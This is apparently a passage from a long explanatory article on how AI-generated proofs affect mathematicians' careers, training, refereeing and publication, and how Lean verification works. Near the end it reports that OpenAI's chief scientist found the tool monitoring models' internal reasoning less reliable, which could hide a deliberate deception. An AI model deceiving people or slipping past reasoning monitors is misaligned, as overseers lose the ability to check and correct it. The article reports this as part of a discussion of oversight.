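Two others use AI for limited tasks. Tomer Schlank, a professor, finds it most effective for literature searches and coding. He has serious ethical concerns about using it to solve problems, because he thinks AI companies' pursuit of profit conflicts with the pursuit of knowledge. Michał Szachniewicz, a fellow in the department, uses it to clean up his lecture notes, but would rather talk about mathematics with people than type questions to ChatGPT.

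The department is trying to restrict AI in some parts of its teaching and use it in others. Several introductory courses banned technology from classes this autumn. Brendan Kelly, who directs the introductory programme, said this was meant to build students' skills and their sense of themselves as learners, and that he wants to balance AI tools with meaningful learning. At a summit at Harvard in September, 24 mathematicians recommended more in-person written and oral exams, as well as training students to use AI in research. These recommendations are compatible, because a student who has passed an oral exam without help is better able to notice when a model's argument is wrong.

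Laura DeMarco, the director of undergraduate studies, said the department was still working out how AI fits into a collaborative culture. She described mathematicians as "a community of explorers together" and was optimistic about its future.

### Other arguments from France and Australia

Isabelle Gallagher, the head of the French Mathematical Society, put some of the blame on mathematicians. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026) writes that the field had made heroes of people for their technical skill and their number of papers in prestigious journals, and had given more and larger prizes to a few people. She adds that mathematicians were amused or even flattered when a foundation offered money for solving a short list of problems. If a field rewards people for solving famous problems quickly, a company that solves them in 88 hours succeeds by that field's standards.

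Gallagher calls AI "doping". Mathematicians first asked ChatGPT to check a bibliography or rephrase a paragraph, then to do a calculation, and then to work out which calculation they needed. Some universities now provide unlimited access. The doping comparison fits the competition for jobs and prizes, where people who don't use AI may fall behind. It fits mathematics itself less well, because a drug-assisted sprint is useful only to the runner, while other people can use a correct theorem however its author found it.

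Melissa Lee was more interested in OpenAI's motives. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), published in the Australian magazine Information Age, she suggests that the company may have wanted to draw attention away from the Navier–Stokes dispute, or to support the idea that it is close to AI that can do almost any intellectual work. That impression could help its planned stock market launch, in which it reportedly hopes for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. These are guesses, and a commercial motive wouldn't make any proof wrong, but it could help explain why OpenAI published hundreds of results on one day before improving the writing.

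Lee also questions whether people can trust the results. One of her senior colleagues tried to read the paper on a favourite problem and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". She asked ChatGPT about at least one of the well-known results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". That is weak evidence, because she doesn't name the result and chatbots can be wrong about proofs. If the result has a complete Lean proof, ChatGPT was almost certainly wrong.

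Lee expects the real test of the papers to be what mathematicians think of them, as it has been for centuries. She notes that reviewing a long technical paper can take years.

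## How is the work of mathematicians changing?

Young mathematicians already report that they choose different problems, share fewer ideas and prove small results faster with AI. Changes to hiring, refereeing and doctoral training are mostly still proposals. In a survey from September and early October 2026, 69.9% of the graduate students and postdocs who answered a question about their plans said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

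That figure comes from *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, the survey by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff. Its 268 respondents, about 85% of them graduate students, came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 80% counts among the 69.9%, so the figure doesn't mean that seven in ten will leave. But almost everyone replied before OpenAI's release, which may have since discouraged more of them.

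### Choosing problems

Mathematicians usually look for a problem that existing methods almost solve. In a post on 8 September, Tao (2026) argued that AI has made such problems much harder to find, because in many areas it has flattened the differences in difficulty that mathematicians relied on to identify them. He also wrote that there is no clear boundary between what AI can and can't solve, partly because progress is fast and partly because AI companies keep their failures secret. In his view, good problems are now scarcer than solutions, and even a rumour that someone is working on one can start a huge AI effort to solve it first.

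This gives people a reason to keep their ideas to themselves, and some already do. One survey respondent is now afraid to share unfinished work, and another thinks you can no longer list open problems or future directions in a paper. A visiting student heard about a lab's work in progress and then sent the lab's leader an AI-generated proof of a problem the lab had decided to work on with little help from AI.

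Secrecy also has drawbacks for the person keeping the secret, who can't ask whether anyone else is working on the same problem without revealing it. Buckmaster, who was at the centre of the Navier–Stokes dispute, argues in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026) that mathematicians have a responsibility to protect the ideas of students and postdocs.

Another option is to choose questions for what they might explain. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, gives the example of ζ(3) = 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, which is about 1.202. Roger Apéry proved in 1978 that this number is not a fraction. Calegari is more interested in the proof than in that result, because the proof hints at a deeper connection between certain functions and arithmetic that nobody has fully explained. He hopes AI will free mathematicians from getting stuck on the first natural conjecture they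 can't prove.

### Proving and writing

Several respondents to the survey now use AI for lemmas. One says a lemma that used to take a few days can now take an hour. Another spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a much shorter one. This respondent was upset, but now leaves such proofs to AI and works on the concepts.

Other mathematicians are less enthusiastic. One gets stuck less often but has missed obvious observations because the AI didn't suggest them. Another asked for a proof of a small lemma and got a faulty one. They may have used very different models, so their accounts don't show how reliable the best models are.

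Access to models also differs. Of the 181 people who answered a question about paying for a subscription, 62% paid at least partly themselves, while 23% had access through a department or university. Many students could afford to run GPT-6 Astra at its cost in First Proof's October test, but could not afford ProofCouncil, which was more successful. A report from the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, lists access to AI among its priorities.

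AI also lets people publish papers that they can't explain. One respondent needed to understand an AI-generated paper to continue a project, but couldn't even work out what its main theorem meant. None of the paper's human authors could help much, and the project stalled for several weeks.

Thirty-two mathematicians attended a Harvard CMSA summit on 22 and 23 October. Their *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that authors understand their papers in detail and take responsibility for the claims, even if a computer has checked them. It also recommends citing whichever account of a result will help the reader most. For example, someone using the theorem on Siegel zeros could cite Kerr's short proof instead of OpenAI's manuscript. This would reward people for writing clear explanations, but the first discoverer could receive fewer citations.

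### Refereeing

An author with a good model may produce a long proof in an afternoon, while a referee may need months to read it. A Lean proof can remove much of the work of checking correctness, but the referee still has to judge whether the result is new and interesting, and whether other people can follow the argument.

Pressure on reviewers was one of the survey respondents' most widely shared concerns, whether or not they liked AI in mathematics. Their concern doesn't show how many more papers journals are receiving. Some of the extra checking also happens before anyone submits a paper. Several professors had given one respondent AI-generated proofs to check, which the respondent found insulting because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker".

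Another respondent suggested that journals should require one author of each paper to submit a video lecture explaining it. That would stop people from submitting proofs they have never tried to understand. But an author could read out a script written by AI, so having the author answer questions live would be a better test. The October summit at Harvard called for places to publish AI-generated results and good exposition, but left the wider subject of publication for a possible future meeting.

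### Why do doctoral students need moderately hard problems?

Doctoral students have a few years to discover something new, and they start with little research experience. Supervisors therefore look for problems that an expert could probably solve but hasn't had time for. For example, a supervisor who has proved a theorem about surfaces might ask a student to extend it to three dimensions. The student follows the old proof until a step fails, then spends months trying to repair it. Most of the repairs don't work, but the student learns what that step was for and which methods are likely to help next time.

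The student can also publish a partial result, such as a proof that needs an extra assumption, and use it to apply for jobs. One respondent's first paper began when an older student needed someone to do "simple but tedious" calculations for a more general version of an earlier result. The respondent learned a lot and gained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate.

AI can now solve many problems of this size in hours. Students who use it may miss out on the months of failed attempts, but if they don't use it, someone else may post a full solution first. One respondent thinks this has made it impossible to publish partial results. Another avoids AI to learn to solve problems, but sees students who use it publishing more. Employers can also judge less about a student's ability from publications than they used to.

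On 10 September, Tao (2026) wrote that people who direct AI at an open problem can get the solution without the insights, collaborations and new questions that used to come with it. A student in the survey compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountains, which you can cross safely without learning what the valley is like or why the bridge had to be there.

Students could practise on problems that AI has already solved, as they do in courses, where the teacher knows the answers. The respondent with the tedious calculations recommends giving students good small projects even if ChatGPT could do them. This would preserve much of the training, but universities would have to give credit for research that isn't new, and students would need the discipline not to look up the answer.

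That discipline may be hard to keep up. *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026) describes a Berkeley student who used to be very motivated but no longer felt like making an effort, because the models could do everything from a prompt.

### Should some problems be off limits to AI?

In early September, Terence Tao proposed declaring some classes of problems off limits to AI. *Pour le salut de la discipline* (Lausson, 2026) reports that Tao wanted to avoid destroying the ecosystem that produces future mathematicians.

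Five days before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) used the problem as an example of the harm AI could do. He pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work, so a solution would make little practical difference to them. The problem was valuable mostly because working on it could lead to new mathematics. He had hoped that people would use AI to solve it and to prepare the next advances. A solution generated mainly by AI could remove the reason to work on the problem without giving people the ideas they hoped to find.

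Aaronson's objection that nobody could enforce a ban applies more directly to Tao, who did propose a restriction, than to the Association for Human Mathematics. It's also hard to decide which problems to reserve. Tao says there is no clear boundary, and a list of only the problems that AI can't yet solve may soon be out of date. A public list would also show companies which solutions would attract the most attention.

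A voluntary rule for students and their supervisors seems more realistic than a ban on companies. One respondent would prefer never to use AI in mathematics but feels pressure to keep up, and would strictly follow a rule that the whole field had agreed on. Chess already has a similar rule, under which players train with computers that can beat any human but can't use them during tournament games. The rule would be harder to enforce for a thesis, because a student writes it over years with nobody watching, whereas a chess game lasts a few hours in front of an arbiter.

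### What does Tao mean by "Math 2.0"?

In October, Tao (2026) made a broader proposal in *Math 2.0*, the slides for a public lecture at Caltech. He describes traditional mathematics as built around a shortage of proofs. Finding a proof usually took expertise, so solving problems was a reasonable measure of how much someone understood. He argues that it is a poor measure now that AI can produce many proofs, and he thinks that pursuing solutions alone is harming the field.

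In "Math 2.0", people would use AI in ways that add to human understanding. Tao gave an example at Harvard on 16 November, according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026). Mathematicians usually test a new method on a few problems, much as doctors once learned about a disease from individual cases. With AI, they could try it on a thousand problems and see where it works, a task that would otherwise take a thousand graduate students. The failures could be as useful as the successes, since people rarely publish them.

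He advised students to sort their tasks by whether they want to keep the skills involved or are willing to lose them. He gives AI most of his coding and literature searches but does the mathematics himself. Students may need to divide their tasks differently, because they may not yet have learned the skills they want to keep.

Lausson (2026), in *« Les mathématiques sont infinies »*, reports that Tao also wants mathematicians to judge each other at the blackboard instead of by the number of problems they have solved. A hiring committee could ask a job candidate to explain a proof and answer questions about it, such as what goes wrong if you remove one of the assumptions. Someone who had only read the proof would find this difficult, even if every line of their paper was correct.

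Two mathematicians at MIT had proposed a similar system the day before OpenAI's release. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want departments to rely more on talks, discussions, oral exams, mentoring and joint work when they hire people and train students. The main drawback is time, because a committee can read hundreds of publication lists but can't spend an afternoon with every applicant. It would probably still choose its shortlist from written applications, so people with few papers might never be assessed in person. Oral tests also favour confident speakers, who aren't always the best mathematicians.

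### Hiring people to work on solved problems

The October summit at Harvard also suggested that departments reading written applications give credit for clear exposition, good conjectures, formalization and work on shared projects. It suggested that they value independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with an AI result as well. Recognizing overlapping work would help people who were close to a solution when OpenAI posted its proof, as long as they could show what they had done.

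Harvard CMSA also suggests that departments temporarily accept research statements that don't include future plans. That seems sensible, since a plan could be out of date within months or give someone else a list of problems to solve with AI.

Calegari wants departments to hire people who look for new questions in fields where AI has solved the famous ones. He cites the classification of finite simple groups as a warning. Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme for it in 1972 and announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, although one part took another two decades. Many mathematicians then lost interest in finite groups, even though good questions remained and the proof needed simplifying. Mathematicians could lose interest in other fields in the same way after the October release, just when people are needed to explain the new proofs.

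He doesn't think the field is running out of work. He says the release barely affected the main problems of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures connecting number theory with other areas. He argues that even solving all of those problems wouldn't finish number theory, just as the periodic table didn't finish chemistry.

### The November panel and "AI vegans"

Prizes and jobs have often gone to the first person to prove a result. On 16 November, the day of Tao's talk at Harvard, four mathematicians held a discussion at MIT about whether this should change. They were Jacopo Borga of MIT, Michael Hopkins of Harvard, Bryna Kra of Northwestern and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University.

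In *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, Chu (2026) reports that Kra wanted to give up the prestige of being first and find other ways to assess understanding. Hopkins replied that people would still want to be pioneers. Kra thought they could be, for instance by explaining how a proof came about. Her suggestion fits the new situation well, but it may not satisfy people who became mathematicians to discover something nobody knew.

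Hopkins also called the AI papers "nonsense". The mathematics can't be nonsense in the many papers with complete Lean proofs, but if the complaint is about the writing, other readers have found the same.

The panel also touched on "AI vegans", mathematicians who refuse to use AI. Chu writes that opportunities are changing both for them and for mathematicians who embrace AI. Etingof and Gerovitch want colleagues to respect the choice not to use it, and the Harvard summit recommended keeping ways to contribute to mathematics without depending on AI.

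Students may find it difficult to decide whether to use AI. One respondent's adviser expects heavy use of it, which leaves less time to learn things slowly. People who refuse AI will probably fall behind if departments keep counting papers. They would do much better, and might even have an advantage, if departments judged people at the blackboard.

### Should students stay in mathematics?

Mathematicians give students very different forecasts. Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in July and announced the same month that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that he felt "quite confident" AI would very soon be far better than people at what professional mathematicians currently do (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

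Daniel Litt described a worst case in which AI produces so much advanced research that there is little reason to keep human experts. He thinks this is unlikely but says mathematicians urgently need to adapt, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) expects that many more mathematicians will be needed and that AI will produce ideas faster than anyone can follow.

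Demand for mathematicians could rise without universities paying for more of them. One respondent to the survey feared that an administrator would rather give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use than spend $40,000 a year on a postdoc. The comparison is misleading if the postdoc also teaches, mentors students and checks the AI's output, but an administrator with a tight budget might still make it.

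Two days after OpenAI's release, Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *What should we tell our students?*, advised students to keep calm and carry on. Several had messaged him while deciding whether to give up on an academic career.

On 20 October, the French mathematician David Madore published *Lettre à un étudiant inquiet* (Madore, 2026), a more cautious answer to a student who was thinking of changing fields. He told the student that he and his colleagues were extremely worried and that he couldn't promise anything about the future. He thinks AI companies are collecting open problems like trophies, although mathematicians posed them as steps towards understanding. Like Gallagher, he also blames mathematicians for attaching too much glory to solving hard problems.

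Madore hopes research will turn towards interesting questions, illuminating points of view and elegant explanations. He believes the world needs more human mathematicians, because a solution is useless if nobody understands it. Even people who use a theorem without reading its proof need someone who understands what it says and when it applies.

He wrote that he would fully understand if the student decided to leave, and didn't try to persuade them to stay. He added that if AI puts promising students off mathematics, that will be the worst harm it has done to the subject.

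## What should people still check and decide?

People who call for human oversight of AI in mathematics can mean very different things. Some want a specialist to confirm that a formal statement in Lean means what its title suggests, which may take a few minutes. Others want mathematicians to keep choosing the questions and understanding the answers, and that requires a whole profession. Still others want someone to supervise the AI systems and the companies that run them. A Lean proof can replace a referee's line-by-line check, but it doesn't teach students mathematics or make AI companies more careful.

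### Checking what a theorem means

Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warned that AI can produce incorrect arguments that are "difficult to distinguish from correct mathematical proofs", Futurism reports. She had signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a June statement that the International Mathematical Union endorses. A complete Lean proof rules out such errors in the argument, but the formal statement it proves can still differ from the intended theorem in ways that a hurried reader would miss.

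Lean is enough to check the proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, but a number theorist has to confirm that the formal statement describes the right region and uses Mathlib's standard zeta function. The statement is only nine lines long, as Leech and colleagues noted. The zeta function is infinite at s = 1, but Lean requires a value there, and Mathlib supplies a finite one. That value isn't zero, so the theorem still means what it should.

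After that, anyone can rely on the theorem without reading the 199-page manuscript. A referee who read it all would probably be a less reliable judge of whether the theorem is true. Even the *Annals of Mathematics* has printed theorems with a missing assumption.

Verification in Lean was not enough to establish that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Atlantico's *IA : la découverte scientifique devient industrielle* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented this result and its two others of 26 October as verified in Lean. But the physicists who examined the first formal theorem for Yang–Mills found that it was too weak. It proved that something exists with some of the theory's properties, but not enough of them to show that it is quantum Yang–Mills theory.

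The proof was better than that theorem suggested, but recognizing this required people who knew which conditions a theory must meet to count as Yang–Mills theory.

The work this kind of checking takes depends more on how many of the definitions are new than on the length of the proof. Mathematicians can quickly check a statement about prime numbers, because Mathlib already has the definitions and many people have used them. A statement about an object defined last year needs a much closer look, especially if other papers rely on it.

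### Choosing the questions

The Fields Medallists who published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September were worried about how mathematicians come to understand and use new ideas, which Lean can't check. They compare major open problems to landmarks and beacons, according to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), an article by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Solving one usually means finding a new method or concept. Mathematicians then give talks about it and simplify it until they can teach it to graduate students or even undergraduates. Some ideas take decades or centuries to become widely used tools.

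The medallists call problem-solving a "tool and proxy" for understanding, in a passage that Gowers (2026) quotes in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. Exam marks are a similar proxy for what pupils have learned, but they stop being a useful one if someone hands out the answers beforehand. The medallists fear that AI companies will spoil open problems in much the same way by using them to measure their models.

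Gowers agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to another cube. He looked at the gaps between consecutive cubes, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61 for the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next ones are 6 and 6. He discovered that repeatedly taking gaps between nth powers always leads to a constant row with the value n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but he understood the topic much better when he met it later in his education.

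Gowers still didn't sign. He thinks some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, while others have the opposite priorities. He didn't want to tell a large share of them, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He also worries that the field could become bitterly divided. If he is right about how much mathematicians differ, no group should set a single goal for all of them. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to some models and free use of others, but has never paid him.

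Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, puts understanding first. He argues that the part of mathematics that machines now produce was always the residue of the work, not its product, and that the field's economics had obscured this difference long before AI models existed.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU in Munich, made a related complaint on Proofs and Prompts. Universities have long judged people by their lists of papers, so he finds it strange to blame machines for producing output efficiently. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to push institutions to change what they reward. The criticism is fair because departments don't need OpenAI's agreement to change how they hire.

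Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard is concerned about knowledge that exists only in machines, and the board of the French Mathematical Society has raised a similar concern. In September, the board warned that a frantic race could endanger shared mathematical culture and, in time, human knowledge, according to Manach (2026), in *L’IA menace la pratique scientifique, déplorent des milliers de mathématiciens*. It also noted a "total absence of collective strategy for the future".

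Keeping knowledge in human minds depends on teaching as well as research. Marshall (2026), in *Vitesse contre rigueur, comment l'IA change la recherche scientifique*, asks who will teach future researchers to think critically when AI solves problems quickly. FA (2026), in *Mathématiques de l’intelligence pas si artificielle*, reviews a short book of the same title by the French mathematician Stéphane Mallat on the mathematics behind AI. FA reports that Mallat ends the book with a plea for teaching and suggests long projects for secondary-school classes. The review appeared about a week before OpenAI's release, so Mallat's plea isn't a response to it.

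### Do people have to understand a result before using it?

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind wrote on Proofs and Prompts that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury". Finding a ship's longitude was once a major scientific challenge, and now anyone with GPS can do it without expertise. He also points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested.

His comparison works well for people who only want to use a theorem. The paper on dividing networks, for example, probably needed only the statement of the Unique Games theorem. The comparison works less well for the field as a whole, because engineers understand GPS and can repair or improve it. If nobody understood the Unique Games proof, people could still apply the theorem, but they would need another AI to adapt the proof's method to a slightly different question.

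Insisting on understanding can also delay useful results. On 27 October the five physicists who had the Yang–Mills proof announced that they wouldn't publish its 1,147 pages until they were certain of it, although mathematicians had called for its release (Lausson, 2026, *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*). They released the remaining material about a month later. Few people outside physics and mathematics would have noticed, but a month's delay could matter a great deal for a result with medical uses.

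This is a good argument against making everyone wait for a full explanation, but a much weaker one against checking formal statements. Checking the statement of the zeta function theorem takes minutes, while understanding the proof takes weeks or months. It seems sensible to use a theorem once it has a complete Lean proof and a specialist has confirmed the statement, and people can explain the proof afterwards.

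Explanations could fall further behind AI's discoveries every month unless universities pay people to write them. Langumier (2026) reports in *« La singularité a déjà commencé »* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects science's next challenge to be understanding what AI has discovered, and has written a short story about it set in 2033.

### Supervising the companies

On 8 October, two days after the release, Hugo Duminil-Copin spoke at a lunchtime seminar on mathematics and AI. The title of his talk translates as "A serious alignment failure of AI in mathematics, 28 days later", according to AgoraVox's *Intelligence artificielle et Mathématiques* (2026). The part before the comma repeats the French title of the medallists' declaration. Duminil-Copin signed the declaration, according to Le Fil IA's *L’IA menace la pratique scientifique, déplorent des milliers de mathématiciens*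 (2026).

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a model pursues the goals people intended. The declaration's central claim, which Gastineau quotes, is instead that the goals of AI companies diverge profoundly from those of mathematicians. Duminil-Copin's title uses "alignment" in this second sense. Alignment between companies and mathematicians can fail even when a model does exactly what its developer asks, such as solving as many open problems as it can.

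Doğan answered the claim with "Well, of course", saying that nobody should expect corporations to share mathematicians' goals. People may still need rules to deal with this conflict, even though he is right that it is unsurprising. Drug companies also have different goals from patients, which is one reason governments require trials before a drug goes on sale.

A working group of 17 people spent eight months on the Leiden Declaration, which Duminil-Copin also signed, according to VU Amsterdam. The group warned that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and advised policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases or popular reports. The Next Web reports that the group also called for much more public oversight of the AI industry and for public computing infrastructure. The group objected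 to companies selling AI models for warfare and mass surveillance.

OpenAI's release shows why the advice about experts is useful. A mathematician could have warned an official that 722 papers did not mean 722 solved problems.

Advising a company or a government doesn't give someone the power to supervise it. Ulrike Tillmann, who welcomed the Leiden Declaration while vice president of the International Mathematical Union, later joined the Advisory Group. Its members could not make OpenAI stop testing advanced problems on private models. Only governments can impose such requirements on every company.

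Aaronson, who has announced a course on the theory of AI alignment at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks alignment in the usual sense matters much more than how the companies treat mathematics. A Lean proof provides no evidence about whether a model is safe to release, because a model that writes flawless proofs could also help someone break into a computer network.

### Does success in mathematics carry over to other work?

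Harris (2026), a Columbia University mathematician who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the AI industry treats proving theorems as a step towards general reasoning. The industry may be right that a model's reasoning ability carries over to law or medicine, but people won't necessarily be able to check the model's work there.

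OpenAI had around 10,000 agents in the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Nobody had to read their messages to find out whether the proof was correct, because the program Lean could check the finished proof. If the same agents had drafted a country's tax policy, there would be no such program to check it.

People would then need other evidence, such as how the agents had reached their conclusions, but this is getting harder to obtain. *Le directeur scientifique d'OpenAI indique perdre le contrôle sur le raisonnement* (Baba Aissa, 2026), published on 7 September, the day before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, reports on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki wrote that the tool the company uses to monitor its models' internal reasoning is becoming less reliable. That made no difference for the proof, but for the tax policy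 it could hide a serious mistake or a deliberate deception.

Companies can also have one AI check another, as Le Fil IA does with news. Its AI agents summarized Manach's article about the medallists' declaration, a second model checked the sources, and, according to the site, nobody read the summary before publication. The summary says the French Mathematical Society complained of a total absence of collective strategy towards large language models. In Manach's article, the society complained about strategy "for the future" and warned about language models separately. Readers would disagree about whether the summary is fair or slightly distorted, and no program can prove which it is.

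A second model may miss the same errors as the first, as happened with Nie's proof about elliptic curves. But in mathematics, people can use Lean as a stricter test.

Klowden and Tao (2026) describe AI's mixed effects in other fields. Translation software, for example, has made international cooperation easier, but a flood of deepfakes and low-quality text followed. A reader who doesn't know the original language can't easily tell an accurate translation from one that is fluent but wrong.

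The Yang–Mills proof shows how hard it can be even to state what people want. For an instruction like "treat this patient well", nobody can write a complete formal statement. Methods from mathematics transfer best to tasks with precise requirements, such as a program that must never write outside its own memory. A computer can check a proof that the program meets this requirement, but people still have to decide whether it is the right requirement.
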